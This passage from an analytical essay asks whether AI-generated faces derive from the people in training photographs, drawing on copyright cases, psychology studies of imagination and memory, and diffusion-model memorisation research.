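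The dilution objection succeeds for most people, because the model doesn't have room for much that is specific to them, but it doesn't defeat a claim made on behalf of the whole group. Dividing the model's four gigabytes by five billion makes each share tiny, but the total is still four gigabytes, and what the model contains about faces still came from pictures of people.

### Dependence on everyone and derivation from anyone

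A population average depends on every member of the population without being a description of any particular one. Suppose a statistician measures 1,000 people and finds that their average height is 170 centimetres. If a woman who is 190 centimetres tall drops out, the average for the rest falls to about 169.98, so the original figure depended slightly on her. But it isn't her height, and there may be nobody in the group who is exactly 170 centimetres tall. The statistician derived the average from all 1,000 measurements together, and it would be odd for the tall woman to say the figure was about her.

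Image generators don't produce averages, but the comparison can be adjusted. The statistician could also fit a curve to the distribution of heights and pick a height at random from it, say 174.3 centimetres. All 1,000 people helped to determine the curve, so the new number depends on all of them. If one of them happens to be 174.3 centimetres tall, that is a coincidence. If the statistician had instead written the measurements on slips of paper and drawn one from a hat, the number would be a real person's height, even if nobody could say whose.

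A generator that produces a new face is doing something like picking a height from the curve, while one that reproduces a memorised photograph is doing something like drawing a slip. Only the reproduced photograph derives from a particular person in a much stronger sense than having that person among its many causes. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the output alone, but faces vary in far more ways than heights do, so a very close match to a training photograph is much less likely to be a coincidence than a matching height.

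An average can still reveal a good deal about one person when the group is small or one member dominates it. If a billionaire joins nine teachers in a room, their average wealth is close to a tenth of the billionaire's fortune. Something similar could happen when a request contains a name that appears in few captions, most of them for photographs of the same person. The average height also carries information about the tall woman, but working out her height from it requires knowing the average height of everyone else and the number of people in the group.

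A generated picture can therefore depend on everyone in the training set without deriving from anyone in particular. Supporters of the training-source view would have a stronger case if they said that generated faces derive from the group and that the group is owed something. One proposal is to pay royalties, but if a company shared $100 million evenly among five billion pictures, each would earn two cents. Goetze thinks payment wouldn't remedy the injustice to artists anyway, because they would still be losing their livelihoods. Supporters also need a reason besides derivation to show that the group is owed anything. Census figures derive from everyone who filled in a form, but few people think the statistics office owes them a share of what others earn from the figures, though many would object if it published their answers.

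## The case that a machine is not an artist who remembers

Someone who holds the human-difference view can still agree that the woman at the window is not derived from any particular person. They object to the earlier assumption that a company may do with a machine whatever a painter may do with her eyes and memory. If they can point to a difference that matters, the reductio about painters does not refute a rule that applies only to machines.

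The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* quotes Jane Ginsburg, a law professor at Columbia, who rejects the analogy because "a human being is not a machine" and because machines make copies "on a very, very big scale". The Alliance, an organisation of creators, adds that a human artist draws on personality, emotion and a lifetime of experience. In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, denies that models learn at all, writing that they "store, access and process information according to prescribed formulas".

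In May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office argued in the training part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they have read or seen, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that creates at superhuman speed and scale. The Office quotes Robert Brauneis, who says training "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". Those rights cover the acts that copyright reserves to authors.

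The report is advice and doesn't bind any court. The U.S. Copyright Office released it a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and a day before the administration reportedly fired the head of the Office, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). It is a pre-publication version, though the Office expects no substantive changes in the final one. The report doesn't conclude that training is unlawful, and it says that training a general model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", which in fair use law means that the use has a new purpose or character and is easier to defend.

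These statements mix at least five separate claims: that training makes copies, that it happens at enormous scale and speed, that machines recall exactly, that they have no life outside the training set, and that they understand and intend nothing. Any of these could be true, and could greatly affect a publisher's income, without showing that a generated face derives from real people.

### Copies and reference photographs

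A developer training a model copies photographs by downloading and storing them, whereas a gallery visitor who only looks at a painting makes no copy that copyright law recognises. The Copyright Office compares training to a student's learning. A student couldn't copy every book in the library and claim fair use on the grounds that she wanted to learn from them. She would have to buy or borrow the books. The Office sees no reason to allow a computer more copying than the student.

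This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that calling the process "learning" excuses everything. But it is an argument for holding a company to the rule that already binds a student, and it doesn't depend on any difference in how the two learn.

Human artists make copies too. Ginsburg mentions an art student who sketches *Las Meninas* to study Velázquez, and says nobody would consider the student an infringer. On this account, the student differs from the developer mainly in the number of copies made. The Committee for Justice, which sent comments to the Office, called temporary copying "a weak peg to hang one's hat on" because people do much the same when they learn from examples.

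Many painters also work from reference photographs. Andy Warhol, for example, made a screenprint of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2023 the US Supreme Court considered whether Warhol's foundation could license the print to a magazine without Goldsmith's permission. The Court held that the magazine use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, which counted against the foundation. It didn't decide whether Warhol had been free to make the print decades earlier. Justice Gorsuch added that showing the print in a nonprofit museum might well have been different.

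The Supreme Court's decision depended on how the Warhol Foundation used the finished picture. The Court did not condemn working from a photograph as such, but being human did not excuse Warhol's copying. The complaint came from Goldsmith, who took the photograph, rather than from Prince, whose face it showed. A complaint about training copies likewise normally belongs to photographers, not to the people they photograph.

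The Office points out in a footnote to its report that developers could train an image model on footage from street-view cars, body cameras and security cameras, but often choose stock photography because they want attractive results. If a developer used security footage instead, photographers would have little to complain about, since such footage contains hardly any of their expression. But the model would then get its faces from people who had never posed for a picture, and the faces it generated would derive from real people just as much as they do with stock photography. Copying therefore affects what the developer owes photographers, but has little bearing on whether generated pictures derive from the people in the training images.

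### Scale and speed

Brauneis's remark suggests why a difference in scale might amount to a difference in kind. Copyright leaves people free to read, look and remember, which does authors little harm because one person can read and produce only so much. A machine without those limits upsets that bargain. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive quoted by the Copyright Alliance, puts Goetze's point about shared understandings in economic terms when he argues that learning by other people was "priced in" but competition from a machine was not.

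The scale of training is a serious argument about livelihoods, but it weakens the case for derivation, because a larger training set usually leaves less of any one person in the result. A generator trained on only ten portraits would probably produce faces much closer to the ten sitters than anything Stable Diffusion normally produces. A federal judge has given a similar example. If the only bridge in a model's training pictures were the Golden Gate, a user who asked for a bridge would probably get an orange-red suspension bridge.

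### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Scale mattered a great deal in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama language models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on 25 June 2025, two days after Judge Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write.

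Chhabria called that comparison "inapt". He wrote that, in its effect on the market, teaching children "is not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought Alsup had used the analogy to dismiss market harm, the most important factor in fair use.

Chhabria was concerned about market dilution. A machine-written romance can take a sale from a human-written one even if the two books have no sentence in common. A single imitator would do too little damage for a court to care about, but a language model can produce millions of books. Chhabria expected that Agatha Christie's sales would probably survive, but that the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. He thought a model that produces high-quality images at will could be expected to do serious harm to the market for such images. He said a court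 should compare the current market with one in which companies train language models without copyrighted books, rather than one without language models, since a model trained only on old, out-of-copyright books might also flood the market.

Meta nevertheless won. The authors had argued instead that Llama could reproduce passages from their books and that they had lost the chance to sell training licences. No expert reported getting more than 50 words of any of the books out of Llama, even with prompts designed for the purpose. Chhabria rejected the licensing argument as circular, because any copyright owner can say that the defendant should have paid for a licence. The authors hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered no meaningful evidence of it. They didn't show that Llama could write competing books, or that such books would take sales from theirs. Meta's expert had found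 no discernible effect on sales shortly after the release of Llama 3.

Chhabria therefore granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim but left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed the books while downloading them. The decision covers only these thirteen authors. He wrote that it established only that the authors "made the wrong arguments" and hadn't assembled evidence for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. He also predicted that authors with better evidence would often win, but the ruling did not depend on that prediction.

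Some commentary on Chhabria's ruling omits that Meta won. Smit writes in a post for Wolters Kluwer that Chhabria came to "the opposite conclusion" from Alsup, and the Copyright Alliance quotes Chhabria several times against the AI companies. Both describe his general opinion fairly, but a reader could easily think the authors had won. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a short summary for its index of cases, gives the outcome as "Fair use found".

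The Alliance cites Chhabria's line "This is not how a human reads a book" in support of the authors' side, but in the ruling the line helped Meta. A group of law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's use had no new purpose. Chhabria answered that a language model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times. He added that a tool anyone can use may multiply creative expression in a way that teaching individuals does not. He therefore found that the differences between people and machines, including scale, made Meta's use *more* transformative, and he counted scale against Meta only when discussing the market.

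Dilution is probably the best legal argument for the human-difference view. It doesn't depend on any claim about derivation, because an illustrator can lose commissions to generated pictures that look nothing like hers. But like Goetze's economic argument, it offers little help to most people who appear in training photographs.

No federal appeals court had directly decided whether AI training is fair use when the Third Circuit heard *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 11 June 2026. Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026) calls the case the first such appeal and says a ruling is expected in late 2026. Ross had trained a legal search tool using summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, report that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether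 Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. The tool is not generative, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes, so the court could decide the case without comparing AI training to how schoolchildren or artists learn.

### Exact recall

When the Copyright Office contrasts imperfect human impressions with perfect machine copies, it compares a person's memory with a company's files. A fairer comparison would match the files with a painter's scrapbook, which also holds exact copies, and the trained model with the painter's memory. The model is too small to hold most of its training pictures intact.

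The novelist David Baldacci makes a similar comparison in testimony that the Alliance quotes. He says he read everything by John Irving but writes nothing like him, partly because, "unlike AI", he can't remember every line. The 50-word limit in the *Kadrey* evidence doesn't fit that picture of AI very well. But that evidence concerns one family of language models, which Meta had adjusted to stop them reproducing text, so it is weak evidence about image generators.

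Of the five claimed differences, exact recall bears most directly on whether generated pictures derive from real people. When a generator reproduces a woman's photograph, the result derives from her in particular, but so would a copy made from memory by a painter with exceptional visual recall. The objection therefore applies to the particular pictures that reproduce a photograph, whether a person or a machine made them. A critic needs evidence that this happens often before extending the objection to generated faces in general.

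### Experience, understanding and intention

Charlesworth writes that a model's "output is a function of its input". The Illusion of More's *AIs Don't Learn Jack Shit About Art* similarly argues that artists turn experience into works and that an AI has no experience. Hume would have answered that human imagination also depends on its input. A critic of the comparison can reply that a person's input includes grief, hunger and being stared at on a train, and that a training set of captioned pictures contains none of these.

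That difference is real, but it matters less for faces than for most things. A painter may know from her own life why a woman at a window would look tired, but she knows what faces look like only from the faces she has seen, including her own in the mirror. Her experience adds something to the painting, but those people are still among its sources. The generator's lack of other experience leads back to the training-source argument that it had no other source of faces. That argument supports a claim for the group but not for any individual.

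Charlesworth also argues that models can't go beyond what they were given. In one experiment cited as evidence, a language model had learned from a text that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel in space. The model could say who Tereshkova was but couldn't name the first woman in space. The researchers inferred "a basic inability to generalize beyond the training data". They ran these tests in 2023 and 2024 on models far weaker than current ones, and a failure to reverse a sentence is weak evidence about pictures. A generator that produces a face unlike any in its training set has gone beyond its examples in the way that matters here.

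The claim about understanding and intention is mostly about credit. A post on The Illusion of More compares generated pictures to a pretty shell that a child finds on the beach and puts on her nightstand. The shell has many qualities of an artwork but isn't one, because no human made it. If the comparison is right, the generator deserves no praise as an artist. It doesn't follow that the picture belongs to or came from somebody else, any more than it follows that the shell was taken from a sculptor.

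The usual reply is that the person typing the request has intentions even if the program has none. Courts and officials disagree about how much this matters. According to Wolters Kluwer, Chinese courts have generally treated image generators as tools, like cameras, and allowed users copyright in the results. The US Copyright Office refused to protect the individual Midjourney images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, reasoning that the program produced them unpredictably and the user didn't control them. A user's intention can also help determine who a picture depicts, as it did when Steyerl asked for a picture of herself. When the user has nobody in mind, the lack of intention is, if anything, a reason not to call the face a picture of a real person.

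### "Learn" and "memorise"

Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, argues that much of this dispute depends on treating metaphors as literal descriptions. Smit traces the circularity in Alsup's ruling to the premise that training an AI model is learning, which Smit rejects as a metaphor. The worry is easier to see without the word "learning". Charging people for learning from a book sounds outrageous, but charging a company for copying a book to adjust several billion numbers sounds much less so.

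But the learning metaphor doesn't always help AI companies. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* used it first, and the law professors in *Kadrey* used it to argue that Meta's purpose was nothing new. They pointed out in their brief that a person's wish to gain knowledge has "never been sufficient for a finding of fair use". People who think of human learning as free will take the word "learn" as a reason to permit training, while those who think of students paying for textbooks will take it as a reason to make companies pay.

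Smit probably overstates how much the metaphor affected the rulings. Alsup accepted the comparison and Chhabria rejected it, yet both found training transformative and ruled for the company on training. They disagreed about whether competition from non-infringing works counts as harm, and a judge could believe that models literally learn and still agree with Chhabria on that question.

"Memorise" causes a different confusion, because computer scientists use it in a technical sense. The legal scholar Guadamuz, commenting on a case against Stability AI, joked that memorising isn't one of the author's exclusive rights, since otherwise a person could end up in court for memorising a poem. The comparison holds only if the model and the person are doing the same thing. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside those models,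 although nobody thinks a singer who knows the words has made a copy.

The critics' word choices also influence readers. Charlesworth prefers to say that models "store" the works, which suggests that each one could be retrieved, but most cannot. Smit adds that the comparison has led people to describe human memory as computer storage, "as if one could open a PDF-file in his brain".

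## What human imagination takes from memory

The argument from human artists starts from the claim that artists build every imagined picture from things they have observed. Hume and Descartes reached similar conclusions by reflecting on their own minds. Psychologists have since tested parts of the claim in experiments. The results mostly support it, but they also suggest that people imagine mainly from general knowledge of how things look, and only sometimes from the memory of a particular person or place.

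### Invented animals

In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals living on another planet. Most gave their creatures the features of Earth animals, such as eyes, legs and matching left and right sides. Ward attributes this to a path of least resistance, in which people think of a familiar animal and change it. Ward and Patterson (2002), in *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought*, report that the familiar features persist even when experimenters ask for something wildly different, and that fiction writers and design engineers show the same tendency.

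*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that tasks like Ward's steer people toward familiar examples. Someone who hears the word "animal" is likely to think of dogs and cows, and might invent something stranger if the prompt were stranger. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as a test of how far imagination can go, but it matters less for portraits, because a painter inventing a face also starts from a familiar category.

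Mixed creatures such as centaurs are harder to explain as altered versions of one familiar thing. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, argue that people still build them according to five abstract schemas, which concern properties such as parts, symmetry and spatial orientation. If they are right, the painters Descartes described, who combined parts of different animals, were following these schemas, probably without knowing it.

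Ward's results support the premise that people invent from what they have seen, but his participants kept features typical of animals in general. A viewer could infer from the drawings that the participants knew of animals with eyes and legs, but not which animals they had seen.

### Imagination in people with amnesia

Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as a trip to the beach last summer, while semantic memory is general knowledge, such as what beaches look like. In 2007 Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that imagination relies on episodic memory. According to their constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, someone imagining next summer's trip retrieves details from several past events and combines them into an event that has never happened. If so, people who have lost their episodic memories should find it hard to imagine new experiences.

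Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five men with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure critical for remembering events. They compared these men with ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. Each man imagined ten scenes, including a beach, a pub and a possible Christmas, and described them aloud. The researchers told the men to invent something new rather than describe a memory or any part of one.

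The patients' scenes averaged 27.54 on a richness scale from 0 to 60, and the healthy men's averaged 45.06. The patients could usually name things that belonged in a scene, but they tended to experience the scene as a set of separate images. Their average score for how well the scene held together as a single place was 0.10 on a scale from −6 to 6, compared with 3.68 for the healthy men.

Hassabis and colleagues doubt that the patients struggled to imagine new scenes because they had no old memories to draw on. The healthy men rated their scenes as not much like their memories, averaging 2.03 on a scale from 1 (nothing like any memory) to 5 (exactly like one). The researchers also gave one patient photographs of relevant objects, along with sounds and smells, so that he wouldn't have to recall these details himself, but his scores did not improve. They suggest that the hippocampus provides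 the spatial setting into which people fit the details, which would mean that the patients had enough material but could not assemble it.

The study is small, and the main scorer knew which men were patients. A second scorer, who didn't know, checked two participants and gave them similar scores. One patient, P01, also did not fit the pattern. He had almost no reliable memories of events in his own life, yet he imagined scenes as richly as the best of the healthy men.

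Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, then gave the same test to Jon, a 28-year-old whose memory problems had been obvious since he was five. Jon scored 42.80 for richness, in the middle of the healthy range. He and P01 had each lost about half the volume of both hippocampi. P01 said that a scene "comes in one shot", but Jon said he had to work at it, filling in the details from a starting point.

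Maguire and colleagues speculate that the surviving tissue was enough for both men to imagine normally. *Shaping the Space*, a 2025 article on mental imagery, accepts this as a possible explanation. The two cases therefore don't show that people can imagine scenes without a hippocampus. But P01's case is evidence against the idea that people need to recall particular events to imagine new ones, as Hassabis and colleagues themselves point out.

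*Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (Squire, van der Horst and colleagues, 2010) challenges the earlier study more directly. The researchers tested five patients with hippocampal damage and one with larger damage nearby, and all six could imagine plausible events in the near future normally. But all six could also remember the distant past, so they still had plenty of old experiences to draw on. The results are therefore evidence about what the hippocampus does, but they provide little evidence about whether people can imagine without memories.

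The ability to recombine familiar elements can also survive amnesia. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients to work out how events might have gone differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people, adding and rearranging elements to find plausible alternatives.

Addis has since revised the 2007 hypothesis and no longer treats memory as the basis of imagination. In the revised account, remembering and imagining are two uses of one process that builds scenes from stored details and general knowledge, and "episodic memories are not special". Part of the evidence is that older adults give fewer specific details than younger adults about both past events and imagined future ones, by a similar amount.

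The amnesia studies are about scenes, and their results may not apply to faces. Hassabis and colleagues note that picturing a single face or object is thought not to depend on the hippocampus. *Missing images*, a review of memory in people without mental imagery, links details such as faces to other regions towards the back of the brain, including the fusiform gyrus.

Still, all five of the original patients kept the general knowledge they had acquired before they fell ill. P01 could imagine a pub because he knew what pubs look like, and he must have learned that from pubs or pictures of them, whether or not he could recall one. A painter can presumably invent a nose in the same way, using what she has learned from thousands of noses without remembering any particular one. So imagination does draw on experience, but in a way that connects an invented face with people in general much more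 than with any one person.

### How much of a face people remember

Even when people remember a particular event, they partly rebuild it. Addis describes experiments in which a doctored photograph helped persuade people that they remembered an entire experience that never happened. In others, people mixed a detail from one experience into their memory of another. A painter recalling a neighbour's face may similarly fill gaps in the memory, for example with another person's chin or a typical one.

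Visual memory can be detailed. In *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall reveal detailed object and spatial information in memory*, researchers showed people photographs of scenes and later asked them to draw the scenes from memory. The drawings included many of the original objects and few that had not been there. Online workers then marked the position and size of each drawn object, and comparison with the photographs showed that the layouts were also accurate.

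Remembering a room well enough to draw it is easier in one respect than remembering a face. A drawing of a room can put the chair in the right corner without showing much about the chair. Faces all have the same parts in nearly the same places, so a drawing that gets only the parts and layout right could be of almost anyone. To draw a recognisable neighbour from memory, a painter has to remember the small differences in shape and spacing that distinguish the neighbour's face from others.

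Recognising something is also easier than reproducing it. P01 and Jon both do fairly well on many tests of recognition and badly on tests of recall. Most people have a milder version of this gap. They would recognise a former teacher in the street but couldn't draw a portrait that anyone else would recognise. It seems likely, then, that painters rarely remember a person's features well enough to redraw them by accident, especially those of a stranger they saw once. This is an inference from studies of scenes and of memory in general, not a measured result about faces. It is weaker for people the painter knows well, such as a sitter they have drawn fifty times or their own children.

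The U.S. Copyright Office was broadly right that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they see. But an imperfect memory can still be recognisably of a particular person, just as a good caricature distorts a face but keeps it recognisable.

### Artists with no mind's eye

The premise about imagined pictures also implies that an artist sees a picture in her head and then copies it out. In *Plural Imagination*, MacKisack, Aldworth and colleagues (2022) trace this idea through five centuries of writing about art. The sixteenth-century theorist Romano Alberti held that a painter cannot produce a figure without first forming a mental image of it. Raphael reportedly said that to paint a beautiful woman he would need to see many, and would then use an ideal that came into his mind. His account is close to the story of Zeuxis and his five models.

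Some artists cannot work like this because they have aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will. *Real-world implications of aphantasia* cites estimates that it affects 2 to 4 percent of the population. Glen Keane, the Disney animator who drew Ariel in *The Little Mermaid*, has aphantasia. The Conversation's *The art of aphantasia* explains that knowing what something looks like is different from picturing it, so Keane can draw Ariel from knowing how she would look, without first seeing her in his mind.

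Many artists with aphantasia work out their compositions on the paper or in the clay. One such artist, in a study by MacKisack and colleagues, works with materials "in order to discover what it might do, how it will appear". The researchers compare this with the fifteenth-century architect Leon Battista Alberti's theory that sculpture began when people noticed a chance likeness in a tree trunk or a lump of earth and improved it. They don't claim that all artists work this way, and think that perhaps most form some image in advance.

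A drawing experiment gives a rough idea of what people with aphantasia remember. *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing* (Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues, 2020) found that they remembered less about objects than other people did but had no such difficulty with spatial layout. The study compared 61 people with aphantasia and 52 with typical imagery, and almost 2,800 online volunteers scored the drawings (UChicago News, *Can't draw a mental picture?*). The two groups did equally well when they copied the picture directly (University of Westminster, *Individuals who cannot generate visual images show difficulties drawing details from memory*), so differences in drawing skill or effort don't explain the result. They also recognised pictures equally well.

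Keane and artists like him invent faces without first seeing them in their minds. This is a problem for anyone who defines the human side of the comparison by inner pictures, because it implies that these artists' invented faces aren't imagined, which seems absurd. The broader premise that imagination draws on memory is easier to defend. Someone who finds a face in a tree trunk hasn't taken its shape from memory, but she can recognize it as a face and improve it only because she knows what faces look like. Since part of the picture comes from the wood, the claim that everything in an imagined picture comes from memory is too strong, but experience still supplies whatever makes it a picture of a person.

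### Unconscious plagiarism

The healthy men in the amnesia study judged for themselves how much their scenes resembled old memories. Such judgments may be unreliable, because people sometimes produce somebody else's idea while believing it is their own, an error psychologists call cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism.

The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran the first experimental test for cryptomnesia in 1989. People in a group took turns naming members of a category. Each person then tried to recall their own answers, and afterwards tried to think of new ones. Participants gave other people's answers as their own in 3 to 9 percent of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). That was more often than chance would predict, particularly when they were trying to think of new answers. A passage quoted by The Marginalian (2014) adds that they made the mistake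 more often in writing than in speech.

The rate of unconscious plagiarism depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. How much they plagiarised also depended on how long they waited before the memory test and how thoroughly they had taken in the words. Asking people whether they are sure is only a partial safeguard. In *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003) found that people were less confident about plagiarised answers than about correct ones, but were still highly certain of a large proportion of the plagiarised answers.

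Later experiments found that people also credit partners with answers that were their own, and that these errors make up an even larger share of what they recall. Both mistakes are easy to understand if memory keeps an idea better than it keeps a record of its source, so mistaking a partner's answer for one's own doesn't show a secret inclination to steal.

The experiments are only weak evidence about painters. A single word is much easier to reproduce whole than a face, and a participant who repeats "trumpet" without knowing where she heard it hasn't copied anything distinctive. But they show that an artist's sincere belief that she invented a figure doesn't prove she did. The only way to find out is to compare the figure with what she had seen.

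### *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs*

Courts had to deal with unconscious copying long before psychologists measured it. In 1970 George Harrison, formerly of the Beatles, recorded "My Sweet Lord". Bright Tunes, which owned the copyright in "He's So Fine", the Chiffons' 1963 hit, sued for infringement. District Judge Owen (1976) had to decide in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* whether Harrison had copied the earlier song.

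Both songs repeat a three-note phrase four times and then a longer phrase, four times in "He's So Fine" and three times in "My Sweet Lord". Neither phrase was new, but all the experts agreed that the pattern was highly unusual, and Harrison's own expert had never come across it elsewhere. The harmonies were identical, and in both songs the second repetition of the longer phrase had the same ornamental note. Harrison accepted in court that the two songs were substantially similar.

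Harrison testified that he had slipped away from a press conference in Copenhagen and begun playing chords on a guitar, fitting the words "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" to them. Other musicians joined in, and the song took shape about a week later in a London studio, where Billy Preston was recording it. Harrison couldn't say exactly how the crucial notes had come about, or whether he or Preston had thought of them.

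Owen believed that Harrison had not copied deliberately. But "He's So Fine" had been one of the top hits in England for seven weeks, and Harrison knew the song. Owen concluded that a combination of notes had pleased Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he didn't consciously remember. Owen held that this was infringement, and "no less so even though subconsciously accomplished".

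Nobody can check whether Harrison unconsciously remembered the Chiffons' song. Owen inferred that he did because the two songs matched closely and Harrison had been exposed to the earlier one. Brown and Murphy's later experiments make that inference more plausible but don't confirm it. Coincidence is the obvious alternative, since both phrases were in common use. The identical ornamental note makes coincidence harder to believe, although Preston, who must also have known the Chiffons' song, may have added it.

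If the similarity had been a coincidence, Harrison should have won, because US copyright law allows someone to independently write a song identical to an existing one. An opinion reproduced by GW Law, George Washington University's law school, quotes the rule that "nothing short of plagiarism will serve". In a Canadian case, Judge Carruthers (1982) found two composers' melodies remarkably similar to that of the man suing them, but rejected his claim of unconscious copying because nothing linked the composers to his work. A claim like Bright Tunes' therefore needs both a link between the earlier work and the later one and a close enough match between them.

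Harrison was free to listen to "He's So Fine", enjoy it and learn from it, but not to publish its tune under his own name, even by accident. Judge Alsup's defence of people who remember what they read is consistent with this, since it doesn't extend to reproducing a book. The comparison with people therefore can't excuse a generated picture that copies a particular photograph. The program's lack of intent wouldn't help much either, since Harrison didn't intend to copy the tune.

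The case also weakens the opposite argument, that human borrowing is harmless because memory always transforms what it takes. Memory usually changes a great deal, but when it doesn't, the law treats the result as copying. Critics therefore can't justify stricter rules for machines by claiming a general exemption for human memory.

Harrison's case was about a tune, which has an author. A face doesn't have one, so a neighbour whose face a painter unknowingly gives to an invented figure would have to complain that people can recognise him.

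## What an image generator keeps of the pictures it learned from

Researchers can train an image generator without a particular photograph, or without any photograph of a particular person, start it from the same noise as before, and see whether the picture changes. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on a human artist, for example to find out what George Harrison would have written if he had never heard "He's So Fine". Researchers can also work out mathematically what a perfectly trained model would do. The mathematics supports the view that generators are copying machines, but most of the experiments with large training sets are evidence against it.

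### A perfectly fitted model can only copy

For any fixed set of training pictures, there is a formula for the best way to remove noise from a picture. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, start from this formula. Treat each picture as a long list of numbers. Let x be a noisy picture, σ the amount of noise in it, and y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_N the training pictures. The estimate of the clean picture with the smallest average squared error is

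D(x, σ) = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² ÷ 2σ²), and dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture yᵢ.

The estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures, in which those nearer the noisy picture count for more. The less noise there is, the greater the difference in weight. Suppose each picture is a single number, the training set contains only 0 and 10, and the noisy value is 4, so the distances are 4 and 6. When the noise level σ is 5, the weights are exp(−16/50), or 0.726, and exp(−36/50), or 0.487, so the estimate is 4.87 ÷ 1.213, or about 4.0. When σ is 1, the weights are exp(−8) and exp(−18). The first is about 22,000 times the second, so the estimate is about 0.0005.

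| Noise level σ | Share of weight on 0 | Share of weight on 10 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.6% | 49.4% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

The estimate is a blend of training pictures when there is a lot of noise, and becomes a copy of the nearest one when there is little. The generated picture moves a little towards the current estimate at each step. As Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, once the generated picture happens to be slightly closer to one training picture than to the others, that training picture gets more weight in the estimate, which pulls the generated picture closer still. With faces, the first estimates would look something like Galton's composites, and the last would be a photograph from the training set.

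A generator that fitted its training pictures perfectly could never produce a new face. Kamb and Ganguli therefore conclude that any originality must come from the models' "failure to achieve the very objective they are trained on".

The ideal denoiser also needs access to every training picture each time it runs, which is roughly how the *Andersen* complaint described Stable Diffusion. But a program that worked this way would produce only copies of its training pictures, and most of the pictures Stable Diffusion produces are not copies.

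Kaiser and Kollmann show how a hypothetical denoiser can produce something new if it is slightly wrong, by an amount δ, about where the training points are. Its estimate is a mix of the ideal estimate and the noisy value it started from. In the example above, with σ and δ both at 1, the estimate for a noisy value of 4 is about 2.0 instead of 0.0005, so generation can end at values other than 0 and 10.

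This toy model explains how error lets a network produce new pictures, but not why those pictures look good. Adding a small random error to every pixel of a photograph produces a grainy copy, not a new face. A full explanation also has to cover why real networks' errors produce convincing faces.

### Why real models fall short of copying

Marion and Wu group the proposed explanations by whether they concern the network's size, the course of its training or its design.

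The argument from size is that the network doesn't have room to copy every training picture. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves, under some assumptions about the data, that a network must grow with the number of training pictures to imitate the ideal denoiser. A much smaller network can hold the pattern behind the pictures. This rules out wholesale copying by a generator with only a few bytes per training picture. The argument is less convincing for smaller training sets, which ordinary networks have plenty of room to memorise, yet they still produce new pictures for much of their training.

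Timing explains those cases better. Two research groups independently found that the number of training steps before a model begins to memorise grows in proportion to the size of the training set. A model trained on 2 million pictures should therefore take about a thousand times as many steps to begin memorising as one trained on 2,000. Marion and Wu experimented with sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small pictures and found that larger sets delayed memorisation, while larger models brought it forward. They conjecture that with most practical training sets, memorisation would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows.

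According to Marion and Wu, the question of why large generators seldom copy their training pictures is "largely resolved". They think the harder question is what a model has learned by the time its training stops. That is also the harder question about where generated faces come from, because knowing that a face isn't a copy doesn't tell us what it is made from.

A generator's pictures depend on the design of its network as well as on its training pictures. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, took 100,000 photographs of faces and rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same scrambled order. Scrambling destroys no information, so an ideal denoiser would do equally well with the scrambled faces. The network did much worse, because it was designed on the assumption that neighbouring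 pixels are related. The engineers who designed it therefore contributed an assumption that holds for photographs of almost anything, but the information about noses still came from the training photographs.

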